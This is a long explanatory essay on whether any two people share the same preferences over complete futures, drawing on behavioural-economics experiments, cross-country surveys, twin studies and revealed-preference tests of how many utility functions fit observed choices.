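Infante and colleagues accept that some errors are clear. Customers who pay more for the same electricity because the tariffs are complicated would rather have paid less. But we know this because the tariffs can be ranked independently, by price, and no similar ranking exists for apples and Mars bars. Infante and colleagues argue that economists who correct people's preferences imagine a rational agent inside each human being, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants, and that neither psychology nor philosophy supports this picture.

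Defenders of correcting preferences for bias don't have to assume that each person has a rational agent inside her. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, similarly suggests treating corrected preferences as the ones a person *should* have, given her own desires and commitments, without claiming that they are already inside her.

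Thoma then raises a different objection, which also applies to this version. A tenant comparing three flats might prefer D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger still and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. The standard argument that such preferences are mistaken is the *money pump*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a stamp collector. If the tenant would pay a little for each exchange she prefers, a landlord could charge her to move from C to D, from D to E and from E back to C, leaving her in the original flat with less money.

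Suppose she accepts this and wants to correct her preferences. Reversing any one of the three is enough, and gives three possible orderings:

- E, D, C, if she gives up her preference for C over E
- D, C, E, if she gives up her preference for E over D
- C, E, D, if she gives up her preference for D over C

Suppose a person has vague desires for space and nature. Rationality requires her to have a consistent preference ordering, but it may not determine which one, and her desires may not either. Thoma argues that until she settles the matter, there may be no fact about which ordering is really hers. Thoma calls the assumption that there must be such a fact the precision fallacy. Bernheim and Rangel avoid it by leaving gaps in the ranking.

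Two tenants with the same circular preferences could therefore correct them differently. A researcher who compared only the corrected preferences would find a disagreement that did not exist before the correction.

### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic held that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them. Their best-known evidence concerns two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A common explanation is that people attend mainly to the odds when choosing, but start from the size of the prize when naming a price. If people had no preference between the bets before they were asked, then neither answer can be a distorted report of one.

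Some advocates of correction say similar things. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who favour steering people towards better choices, describe a cafeteria where customers take whatever is displayed most prominently. Infante and colleagues quote them as saying that such customers have no preferences before somebody arranges the counter.

One reply is that the construction follows rules. Bernheim and Rangel discuss *coherent arbitrariness*, a pattern found by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. An irrelevant number can shift how much people will pay for things, but for any given number their choices are consistent. A high number might raise what a woman would pay for both an ordinary wine and a good one, but she would still pay more for the good one. People also have some preferences they don't need to construct, such as preferring a lower bill for the same electricity.

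The idea that people construct their preferences applies most strongly to complete futures. When no general attitude, such as a dislike of toothache, already settles a comparison between two futures, people would have to construct an answer, and that answer might depend on which part of the description came first.

### Sharing a ranking that has gaps

If people's rankings have gaps, "having the same preferences" could mean having exactly the same ranking, gaps included. It could also mean agreeing wherever both have a view, so that some complete ordering would fit both people. We can call such rankings *compatible*.

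Unlike sameness, compatibility isn't transitive. Hana has no settled preference between the mug and sums from $3.12 to $7.12. Suppose Omar's range runs from $4 to $9 and Petra's from $8 to $12. Omar's range overlaps both of the others, so his preferences are compatible with Hana's and with Petra's, but Hana's and Petra's ranges don't overlap, so their preferences aren't compatible with each other.

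| | Always takes the mug over | No settled view | Always takes the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | less than $3.12 | $3.12 to $7.12 | more than $7.12 |
| Omar | less than $4 | $4 to $9 | more than $9 |
| Petra | less than $8 | $8 to $12 | more than $12 |

Hana and Omar are compatible, because an ordering that values the mug at $5 fits both. Omar and Petra are compatible too, because an ordering that values it at $8.50 fits both. But Hana and Petra are not compatible, because Hana would rather have $7.50 than the mug and Petra would rather have the mug. If all three had complete orderings and Omar's matched both of the others, Hana's and Petra's would also match each other.

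Two people's preferences can be incompatible even if they don't contradict each other about any pair. Suppose Quentin ranks A above B and C above D, while Rosa ranks B above C and D above A, and neither has any other preferences. They have ranked no pair in common, but an ordering that fitted both would have to put A above B, B above C, C above D and D above A, which is impossible.

People can also share preferences without sharing an ordering, if those preferences aren't transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Someone who likes unsweetened coffee can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Many people who take their coffee black probably have the same preferences. No utility function fits any of them, because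 indifference between neighbouring cups would give every cup the same utility, including the first and the last.

A person whose preferences over complete futures have gaps or circles has no full ordering. Her partial ranking may still be strictly unique, because two people can differ in where their gaps are as well as in how they rank futures. But if she has many gaps, her ranking is compatible with many other people's, so it is harder to say that she disagrees with everyone.

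### Which way bias pushes

The commenter assumed that biases make people's orderings more individual, but that depends on how the biases vary from person to person. If two people have the same unbiased preferences, face the same frame and respond to it equally, they will choose alike however strong the bias is.

A bias that most people share can hide differences between them. In the pension example, when employees have to sign up, two picked at random make different choices 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 per cent of the time. With automatic enrolment, they differ only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time. Automatic enrolment can make employees' choices more alike without changing what any of them thinks about saving.

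Biases make people choose differently if some are more susceptible than others. *Loss aversion* is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose Saul weights them equally and Tess counts losses double. Each is offered a bet with an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. Saul values the bet at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = $2.50 and accepts, while Tess values it at 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 2 × 10 = −$2.50 and refuses. If her extra weight on losses is an error that she would disown, correcting it would make them agree, but if she really minds losses that much, they have different preferences.

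Random variation, or noise, also makes people's answers differ. Kaj Sotala, in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, describes a model in which attention wanders between the possible results of each act until one act has gathered enough support. A person may then choose differently on two occasions because a different result held her attention. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, analysed 948 problems in which people chose five times in a row between a gamble and a sure sum. More people contradicted themselves when the gamble's possible results were further apart (correlation 0.53), which suggests that harder choices produce more noise.

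Suppose two people have identical preferences but each gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, at random. They will give different answers to 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of questions. With enough questions, nobody else will have the same list of answers. But if either of them answered the same questions again, she would also change 18 per cent of her answers. Noise can therefore make a person's answers strictly unique, but it can't make her preferences effectively unique, because that requires her answers to differ from other people's by more than they vary when she is asked again.

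### Boxes with and without risk

An experiment in Oprea's *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024) offers a way to estimate how much of what looks like taste is error. Economists have long known that people tend to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and that the pattern reverses for losses. Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained this *fourfold pattern* with *prospect theory*, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Many economists treat the pattern, along with loss aversion, as part of people's preferences about risk.

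Oprea described each gamble as a hundred boxes of money. In one gamble, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty, and the participant would receive the contents of a random box. He then offered the same boxes under a rule that paid the average of all hundred. This "mirror" of the gamble pays $22.50 for certain, so anyone who wants more money should value it at $22.50, whatever she thinks of risk.

In the main experiment, which 184 people took online, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People varied a great deal, but those who showed the patterns more strongly in one task tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14 per cent showed the patterns in the gambles alone. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour comes from the difficulty of valuing complicated things, and is weak evidence of people's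 tastes for risk. In a group of students with five times the incentives, the fourfold pattern was only 82 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, and loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong.

Uri Simonsohn, writing on the blog Data Colada, argued that the experiment had simply confused people. In an analysis with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu, he found that 75 per cent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Of all participants, 21 per cent gave incoherent answers, such as valuing 10 boxes of $25 more than 90 of them, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

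Simonsohn also showed how careless answers can imitate the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is far too much for 10 boxes, worth $2.50, and far too little for 90. People who answer carelessly in both tasks will also produce a correlation between them, a point made in the revised abstract in Wu's *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (2025).

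Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. Even among those who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors showed the fourfold pattern, and the correlation with the gambles was about as strong. Oprea correctly noted that the critics' result depended on using the median, but averages are especially sensitive to random answers, and Simonsohn found that 12.4 per cent of the people with no comprehension errors still gave incoherent valuations.

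A larger study supports the critics on the main point. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested more than 4,000 people and checked whether they understood that the riskless tasks involved no risk. Among those who did, aversion to small risks remained common in the risky tasks but was much weaker in the riskless ones. So more of people's measured taste for risk is probably genuine than Oprea's figures suggest. But the checks on understanding missed a substantial share of the riskless choices that were plainly improvable, so people can understand a task and still choose badly. Enke and Graeber suggest that some odd choices between gambles reflect people's imperfect information about which option is best for them, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes.

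Complete futures are more like the mirrors than the gambles, because nothing in a complete future is left to chance. A mirror is a sure outcome with a complicated description, and Oprea and his critics agree that many participants valued the mirrors wrongly. The participants' answers differed widely, even though they presumably all preferred more money to less. A complete future is far more complicated than a hundred boxes, so we should expect two people with identical preferences to give different answers if we could ask them to rank a set of such futures.

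## What evolution, culture and personal experience do to preferences

Besides bias, the LessWrong commenter gave acculturation as a reason why no two people have the same ordering. People from different cultures clearly want some different things. But sharing a culture could also make people's orderings more alike, and so could belonging to the same species.

### The evolutionary case for similarity

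Human livers all work in much the same way. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, gives two reasons. One is natural selection. If people survive best when their livers produce about 30 units of some enzyme per litre, selection moves everyone towards 30 over many generations. The other is common ancestry. Humans have interbred so much that their genomes differ by only about 0.1 per cent.

Some authors expect natural selection to have made people's minds alike too. People's preferences affect what they do, and therefore how many children they have, so selection should act on preferences. Schulz quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's hypothesis that selection has made humans "a population of hyper-similar individuals". Goldman wanted to explain how we can judge what a gain or loss is worth to someone else by imagining ourselves in their place, which works only if their minds are like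 ours. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued for the psychological unity of humankind on the grounds that if one anatomy book can describe every human body, a similar book should be able to describe every human mind. MugaSofer's belief in a shared morality depends on a premise of this kind.

If the argument works, it establishes that people want things on the same scale, so we can compare how intensely they want them. It doesn't follow that they have the same preference ordering. Schulz points out that which wants are useful depends on a person's situation. A fisherman benefits from wanting a new net and a shepherd from wanting a ram, so selection should favour minds that adjust their wants to their circumstances.

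A human genome also has about three billion letters, so a difference of 0.1 per cent means that two people differ in about three million places. As with Nadia and Otto's rankings of a thousand futures, a tiny share of a very large number still leaves many differences.

### Where the comparison with livers fails

One of Schulz's objections to the argument is that even if selection keeps a trait within a range, the remaining variation may matter. Most leaves on a sugar maple are about 4.5 inches across, but some are 3 inches and others 6, so one leaf can be twice as wide as another. People's preferences could be broadly similar and still differ that much.

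Selection makes everyone alike only if there is a single best way to be. Suppose a bold hunter and a cautious gatherer both feed their families well, while someone in between does badly at both jobs. Selection would then preserve both types. If a wide range of temperaments did equally well, people could end up anywhere in that range. Bodies differ in this way too. Tibetan highlanders, for example, seem to produce haemoglobin differently from other populations.

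Schulz's main objection is that humans learn many of their preferences from the people around them. Whether someone eats cooked shellfish or enjoys music with microtones makes little difference to their survival. We may have evolved an ability to pick up local preferences instead of one universal set. If so, common ancestry gives no reason to expect people's learned preferences to match. Schulz accepts that evolution has probably made some desires universal, including those for food, sex, shelter and company.

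Some broader priorities may be nearly universal as well. Bae, Syropoulos and colleagues, in *Altruistic, More than Reputational Concerns, Drive Legacy Motives, Values, and Aspirations*, analysed answers from more than 900,000 people in over 100 countries. People generally endorsed altruistic motives, such as leaving something useful to future generations, more strongly than egoistic ones, such as preserving their own name. The strength of this tendency varied between nations. Such agreement settles only some comparisons between futures, because two people who both care more about helping others than about fame may still disagree about whom to help first.

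### A society with a founding myth

Schulz thinks people learn how intensely to want things as well as what to want. In the Bible, Jacob tears his clothes in grief and refuses to be comforted, while Stoic lecturers taught restraint. A utility scale needs a zero and a unit, and people can learn both from stories. People who learn to expect a life without pain have a different zero from people who learn that pain is unavoidable. People who learn to ignore anything short of serious damage have a larger unit than people who learn to avoid slight discomfort.

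To show how a whole society could come to share a scale, Schulz wrote a computer simulation with the following steps:

1. Ten families settle in a new place. Each picks one of 100 farming practices and one of 100 utility scales at random. One practice is the best, but nobody knows which.
2. The family that happens to farm closest to the best practice determines the society's founding myth, which includes both its way of farming and its utility scale.
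3. Each family has a fitness of (100 − the distance between its practice and the best one) ÷ 100. It reproduces with a probability equal to its fitness plus a constant. Its utility scale makes no difference.
4. Children copy their parents' farming and utility scale, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1.
5. As they grow up, the children move towards the myth. A child's new scale is her old scale + d × (1 − b) × (the myth's scale − her old scale). Here b is how attached people are to their own ways, and d is how closely learning the myth's scale is tied to learning its farming advice. Both run from 0 to 1.
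6. The farming part of the myth moves slightly closer to the best practice, while its utility scale stays the same. The older generation dies and the cycle repeats.

Suppose b is 0.5, d is 1 and the myth's scale is 75. A child who starts at 20 moves halfway to 75, to reach 47.5. If her son copies her exactly, he starts at 47.5 and moves to 61.25, and his own child reaches about 68.

In one of Schulz's runs, everyone ended up with a scale between 70 and 80, and in another, between 25 and 35. The two societies' scales differed only because the most successful founding family happened to have a different scale in each. That family's scale spread because people learned it from stories that also contained useful farming advice.

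We can work out roughly how much variation remains within a society. Let k = d × (1 − b), the fraction of the gap that each generation closes, and let V be the variance of people's scales. Copying errors add 1 to the variance, and moving towards the myth then multiplies it by (1 − k)². The variance stops changing when

V = (1 − k)² × (V + 1), which gives V = (1 − k)² ÷ (1 − (1 − k)²).

The standard deviation settles at about 0.6 if each generation closes half the gap, and at about 2 if it closes only a tenth. For scales picked at random from 1 to 100, it would be 29. This calculation treats family lines as independent, but it fits Schulz's finding that variation stayed low even for small values of d.

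The convergence comes from step 5, in which Schulz assumes that children move towards the myth, so the simulation isn't evidence that real children do. It does show that a useless trait can spread through a society if people learn it along with a useful one. The variation never falls to zero, because every generation makes new copying errors. Members of such a society would have very similar scales, but probably no two would have the same one.

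Schulz's simulation is more about how strongly people want things than about what they want, and changing the scale doesn't change an ordering. To simulate orderings, we would have to replace the scale with something like the amount of money a person would give up for a grand funeral. The simulation's steps would work the same way for any preference that has little effect on how many children people leave.

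### Whether a mix of groups could make someone unique

If acculturation works as in the simulation, it makes people within a society more alike while allowing differences between societies to grow. It could therefore explain why a Norwegian and a Nigerian rank futures differently, but not why two Norwegians who share a culture do.

The commenter could reply that everyone belongs to more than one group. A Norwegian woman may also be a Pentecostal, a nurse and a chess player, and few other people have the same combination. With 33 groups, each containing a random half of the world's population, there would be 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possible combinations of memberships, which is more than the number of people.

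But belonging to an unusual combination of groups makes someone's preferences unusual only if the groups influence what she prefers. We can find out how much influence they have by comparing the differences between groups with the differences within them.

### Differences between countries

Earlier studies of how preferences vary between societies mostly relied on small or selected groups, such as university students. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which used representative samples from 76 countries with about 90 per cent of the world's population. The polling company Gallup interviewed 80,000 people for the survey in 2012.

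To measure patience, interviewers offered people a hypothetical choice between a sum today and a larger sum in a year. They raised or lowered the later sum after each of five answers to estimate the amount at which the person was indifferent. They also asked how willing people were to give up something now for a greater benefit later. The researchers had chosen the questions by testing which best predicted choices in experiments with real rewards, and they adjusted the sums to each country's household income.

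The variance of people's answers has two parts: the variance of the countries' averages, and the average variance within countries. Falk and colleagues calculated the share that lies between countries:

| Trait | Share of variance between countries |
|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity (returning favours) | 12.0% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% |
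| Negative reciprocity (punishing unfairness) | 7.0% |

These shares are small even though, for each trait, about four in five pairs of countries had averages that differed by more than chance would explain. Average patience was 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean in the United States, Canada and Australia, and 0.21 below it in South America. But if patience follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups, a random South American will be more patient than a random person from the other three countries about a quarter of the time.

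Noise makes the countries' shares look smaller than they are. The interviewers had less than ten minutes for all six traits, and careless answers count as variation within countries. If half of the variation in patience within countries is noise, the countries' share of the real variation rises from 13.5 per cent to 13.5 ÷ (13.5 + 43.25), or about 24 per cent. Most of the real variation is still between people in the same country.

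The trust question was whether other people have only the best intentions, so the answers partly reflect beliefs about others. Those beliefs needn't affect how people rank complete futures.

National surveys may miss some of the largest cultural differences. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues organised games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. These offers depend on beliefs as well as preferences, since a selfish player who expects others to reject low offers will make a generous one.

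### Separating individuals from noise

*Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others* (Hester, Xie and Hehman, 2021) analysed first impressions of faces from 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person rated 120 faces twice on one of 13 traits, such as attractiveness or trustworthiness. The repeat ratings avoid the problem with noise, because if someone rates a particular face unusually high both times, this is probably a stable reaction and not a slip.

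Countries and world regions explained 3.2 per cent of the variance in the ratings. Differences between raters in how high they rated faces overall explained 29.1 per cent, but these differences don't affect how anyone ranks the faces. Only four of the parts that Hester and colleagues measured do:

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between faces that raters agree on | 10.0% |
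| Individual raters' reactions to particular faces | 15.6% |
| Countries' reactions to particular faces | 0.6% |
| Regions' reactions to particular faces | 0.5% |

These parts add up to 26.7 per cent. Individual reactions make up 58 per cent of that total, and reactions specific to a country or region make up only 4 per cent. Hester and colleagues again found little variation between countries in a second data set of 7,007 people in 41 countries.

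The faces are a narrow test of preferences. An impression that someone is trustworthy is a belief about them rather than a preference. The people in the main study were also 23 years old on average, so they may have had more in common across countries than their grandparents would. But noise can't explain why differences between countries account for so little of the variation here.

### Ethnic groups and the children of migrants

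Countries are large, so smaller groups might have more distinctive values. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortin and Wacziarg (2016), in *Breakdowns of social consensus*, compared ethnic groups within countries using the World Values Survey, which covers people's norms, values and attitudes. They measured diversity by the probability that two random people give different answers to a question. They then calculated the share of this diversity that lies between groups:

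share between groups = (diversity in the whole country − average diversity within groups) ÷ diversity in the whole country.

Their example is whether two Ethiopian peoples, the Amhara and the Oromo, think children should be obedient. If two-thirds of each group say yes, the share is 0, because knowing a person's group doesn't help us guess her answer. If all the Amhara say yes and all the Oromo say no, the share is 1.

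Now suppose the groups are the same size, and two-thirds of the Amhara and one-third of the Oromo say yes. Two people chosen at random from the whole population disagree with probability 0.5. Two people from the same group disagree with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.44. Differences between the groups therefore account for only 11 per cent of the disagreement, although the groups have opposite majorities.

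Desmet and colleagues found an average share of 1.2 per cent. With two equal groups, we would get this share if about 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other answered yes to a question. The share was lower in Western Europe and Latin America and higher in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017), a later version of the research, reports that ethnic identity does help to predict people's values, so the influence is real but small compared with the differences within each group.

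Even the differences between countries may not all come from acculturation, because countries also have different laws, wages and schools. Migrants' children help separate these causes, since they live under the same laws as their neighbours but have parents from elsewhere. The economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli studied American-born women whose parents were immigrants. These women tended to work more if women in their parents' home country worked more, and to have more children if women there had more children.

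*The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, by Becker, Borner and colleagues, also finds evidence that people pass on differences in patience and risk taking through culture. But parents pass on genes as well as customs, and a family's wealth or its contacts in the new country may also affect what the children do. Comparing migrants' children with their neighbours can't separate all of these influences.

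### How twin studies work

Comparing twins is one way to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants on which people differ. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, the standard method is to attribute the extra similarity to genes.

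The method divides the variance of a trait into three shares that add up to 1:

- A, for the effects of genes, also called *heritability*
- C, for the environment that twins have in common, such as their parents' income and religion
- E, for everything that makes identical twins differ

Identical twins have A and C in common, so the correlation between them should be A + C. Fraternal twins share only half of A, so their correlation should be A/2 + C. Solving these equations gives

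A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

C = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

E = 1 − identical correlation.

Suppose the correlation between twins' patience scores is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. The estimated shares of the variance are then 0.4 for genes (A), 0.1 for the environment that twins share (C) and 0.5 for everything else (E). E includes measurement error as well as personal experience. If the correlation between the same people's scores on two tests is 0.8, then 0.2 of the variance is noise, which leaves 0.3 for personal experience and chance events in the twins' development.

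The method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more similar than fraternal twins'. If parents are more likely to dress identical twins alike and send them to the same clubs, and this affects the trait, the method will attribute too much to genes. A heritability of 0.4 for patience means that genetic differences account for 40 per cent of the variation in patience in one population under its current conditions, so the figure can change if the environment does. It doesn't mean that 40 per cent of any one person's patience comes from her genes.

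Twins are also useful for testing the reply that each person belongs to a unique mix of groups. Twins who grow up together usually share a country, ethnic group, religion, social class and home town. If those groups account for most of what makes people's preferences distinctive, these twins should have nearly the same preferences.

### Twins rating faces

Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015) describes an experiment led by the psychologists Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer. They first studied the preferences of more than 35,000 volunteers online, then asked 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins to rate the attractiveness of 200 faces.

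Medical News Today reports that two people picked at random shared only 48 per cent of their preferences in faces. That figure is adjusted for how much people's ratings varied when they saw the same face again, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Identical twins also differed a great deal, and Wilmer said that genes and families had very little influence on individual tastes. He suggested that friendships, a first boyfriend or girlfriend, or social media might explain the differences, but the researchers hadn't identified which experiences mattered.

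Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, re-analysed the twins' ratings of faces, along with their ratings of abstract images and scenes, and found a larger role for genes. They measured how high each person's ratings were overall and how typical her taste was, using the correlation between her ratings and the average ratings of everyone except her and her twin. Genes explained 26 to 41 per cent of the variation in these measures, and a second sample of 1,231 twins gave similar results. The exception was the typicality of taste in abstract images, for which they found no genetic effect and the environment that twins share explained 29 per cent of the variation.

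Neither measure shows whether twins have the same preferences. Someone who rates everything higher than her brother does may still rank everything in the same order. Bignardi and colleagues also point out that two people can have equally typical tastes and still disagree. Suppose most people rank four faces A, B, C, D. One twin ranks them B, A, C, D and the other A, B, D, C. Each reverses one pair in the common ranking, so they are equally typical, but they disagree about two pairs. Germine and Wilmer's original measure was also close to a measure of typicality, so its heritability of 22 per cent doesn't settle how much genes affect which faces people prefer.

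Bignardi and colleagues therefore also directly compared the ratings of the two twins in each pair, using matched pairs of unrelated people of the same sex and similar age as a baseline. If the ratings follow bell curves, we can convert each correlation to a Kendall distance as we did for Nadia and Otto, by dividing the angle whose cosine is the correlation by 180 degrees.

| Pair | Average correlation between ratings | Angle | Kendall distance |
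|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 0.64 | 50° | 0.28 |
| Fraternal twins | 0.60 | 53° | 0.30 |
| Unrelated people | 0.54 | 57° | 0.32 |

By this estimate, unrelated people disagree about the order of 32 per cent of pairs of images and identical twins disagree about 28 per cent, so having the same genes and childhood home makes only a small difference to which images people prefer. Some of the remaining disagreement is noise. Bignardi and colleagues reduced it by excluding people whose repeated ratings were very inconsistent and averaging everyone else's, but most of the images appeared only once.

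Other research on faces mostly agrees. According to *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, about half of the variation in people's impressions of faces comes from differences between observers, and twin studies trace these differences largely to environments that twins don't share. But genes can matter more for a specific taste. *Variation in Women's Preferences Regarding Male Facial Masculinity* analysed 2,160 twins and siblings and found that genes explained women's preferences for masculine faces better than circumstances such as whether they wanted a short or a long relationship. Bignardi and colleagues put the heritability of this preference at 33 per cent.

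### Twins and money

The economist David Cesarini and colleagues used experiments to measure Swedish twins' willingness to take risks and to give money away. They estimated that genes explain about 20 per cent of the variation in each. Random errors in measurement lower such estimates because they make identical twins look less alike. If half of the variance in the answers came from random error, genes would explain about 40 per cent of the stable differences between people.

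Estimates of the heritability of trust are generally low. *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* reports that earlier studies put it between 10 and 31 per cent. One of these studies, *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014), found almost no genetic influence in a sample of about a thousand people. A natural explanation is that people learn to trust when others cooperate with them and become wary when others take advantage of them. Such learning changes their beliefs about other people, but not necessarily their final preferences.

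### Which influence does most to set people apart

In these studies, personal history does more than culture or genes to make people's tastes distinctive. Identical twins from the same home disagree about which images are attractive almost as often as strangers do, and these disagreements can't come from the genes or culture the twins share.

This conclusion is firmer for faces and pictures than for other things people care about. Genes explain a fair share of the differences in risk taking and giving, and country explains more of the differences in patience than in reactions to faces. Nobody has asked twins to rank whole futures. Twin studies also count whatever variation remains after subtracting genes and upbringing as what twins don't share. That remainder includes experience in the ordinary sense, accidents of development, and measurement noise, which doesn't make anyone's preferences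 effectively unique.

Genes could still be enough to make most people's orderings strictly unique. Apart from identical twins, everyone has a different genome, and even a slight genetic influence on how much someone cares about health or novelty could reverse a few comparisons among a vast number of futures. For identical twins, separate experiences provide many other sources of difference.

The twin results also limit the reply about mixed groups. Country, religion and social class can't explain why twins who share all three disagree. Groups that only one twin joins, such as a profession, a circle of friends or a spouse's family, might explain it. The LessWrong commenter could count all of these as acculturation, but if every friendship has its own culture, acculturation includes much of what we normally call personal experience.

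## How closely people's preferences agree when measured

Twin studies and cross-country surveys usually compare people on one trait or one set of pictures at a time. Economists have also asked how many utility functions are needed to explain everything a group of people bought or chose. A number close to the size of the group would support the LessWrong commenter. The answers so far range from five to more than a hundred and depend heavily on how many choices the researchers observe from each person.

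### Testing whether two people could share a utility function

Suppose Uma and Viktor each spend $12 on apples and pears, and both always prefer more fruit to less. They shop at different markets.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost of the other person's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 pears | $9 |
| Viktor | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 pears | $9 |

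Uma could have bought Viktor's basket and still had $3 for more fruit, so she prefers her own basket to his. By the same reasoning, Viktor prefers his basket to hers. A shared utility function would have to give each basket a higher number than the other, so Uma and Viktor don't share one.

On a graph of apples against pears, the baskets that cost exactly $12 form a straight line for each shopper, and the two lines cross. A conflict can appear only if each shopper picks a basket that the other could have afforded. If both had instead bought mostly the cheaper fruit, with Uma taking 8 apples and 2 pears and Viktor the reverse, each basket would have cost the other shopper $18, and a single utility function could account for both choices. If Viktor had faced Uma's prices with only $6 to spend, their lines would not have crossed, and nothing they bought could have revealed a conflict.

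With three or more goods, several people's choices can conflict even if no two of them do. Suppose Wanda could have bought Xavier's basket and had money left over, Xavier could have done the same with Yara's, and Yara with Wanda's. A shared utility function would have to rank Wanda's basket above Xavier's, Xavier's above Yara's, and Yara's above Wanda's, which is impossible. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some continuous utility function accounts for any set of choices that contains no such circle. Researchers therefore don't need to guess a formula to test whether people could share a utility function.

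Two people can pass the test without sharing a utility function. When one function fits both people's choices, many others do too, and the two people may rank a pair of baskets differently if their choices don't show which one each prefers.

### The fewest types that fit

A preference type is a group of people whose observed choices could all come from one utility function. In *How many types are there?*, Crawford and Pendakur (2013) looked for the smallest number of types that would account for a whole data set. They found that four or five were enough for 500 observations.

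Crawford and Pendakur used data on Danish households' purchases of six kinds of milk, with one month of purchases per household. From Liang's re-analysis of their figures in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (2016), we can work out how many households a given number of preference types covers.

| Number of utility functions | Households covered | Share of households | Households added by the last function |
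|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 321 | 64% | 321 |
| 2 | 421 | 84% | 100 |
| 3 | 474 | 95% | 53 |
| 4 | 492 | 98% | 18 |
| 5 | 500 | 100% | 8 |

The coverage figures are approximate and may be slightly too low, but no single function covers more than two-thirds of the households.

Liang argues that the fifth function probably reflects mistakes. A household that bought the wrong carton might fit none of the first four functions, so we would need a fifth to account for a preference that nobody has. Liang proposes adding a function only if it accounts for more additional households than we would expect to make mistakes. If 5 per cent of the 500 households chose by mistake, a function would have to account for at least 25 more households, so we would keep three. If the error rate is at least 1.6 per cent, we would keep at most four.

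We can't conclude that Danes have only four or five utility functions between them, because each household contributed only one month of data and so had few chances to conflict with any other. An experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices shows how much this matters. In *Revealed Differences*, Castillo and Freer first treated all 29,550 choices as if they came from different people, as Crawford and Pendakur's method would, and needed only 11 types. When they kept each person's 25 choices together, they needed 131.

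*What Types are There?* (Cosaert, 2019) showed that finding the smallest number of types is equivalent to a well-known problem about colouring networks. We draw a dot for each person and a line between any two people whose choices conflict. We colour the dots with as few colours as possible so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, and each colour is a type. The minimum number of colours is fixed, but there may be many ways to assign them. Someone who conflicts with nobody could join any type, so being in the same type is weak evidence that two people want the same things.

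### When people also contradict themselves

In the Dutch experiment, people divided money between two assets whose prices changed from one choice to the next. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to be that one. Many participants contradicted themselves, so under the simple test, no single utility function would have fit all the choices that any one of them made.

Castillo and Freer therefore measured how badly each person's choices contradicted one another. Their main measure is the smallest share of the person's budget that we would have to treat as wasted for the contradictions to disappear. They count two people as different if their combined choices imply more waste than either person's choices do alone. For example, suppose Uma's choices imply 3 per cent waste and Viktor's imply 5 per cent. The two count as different if their combined choices imply 12 per cent waste,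 but not if they imply 5 per cent.

By this standard, the average participant differed from 695 of the other 1,181. The largest of the 131 types had 20 members and the smallest had one. Sex, education and income explained little about which pairs of people differed, although somewhat more types were needed to account for men's choices than for women's.

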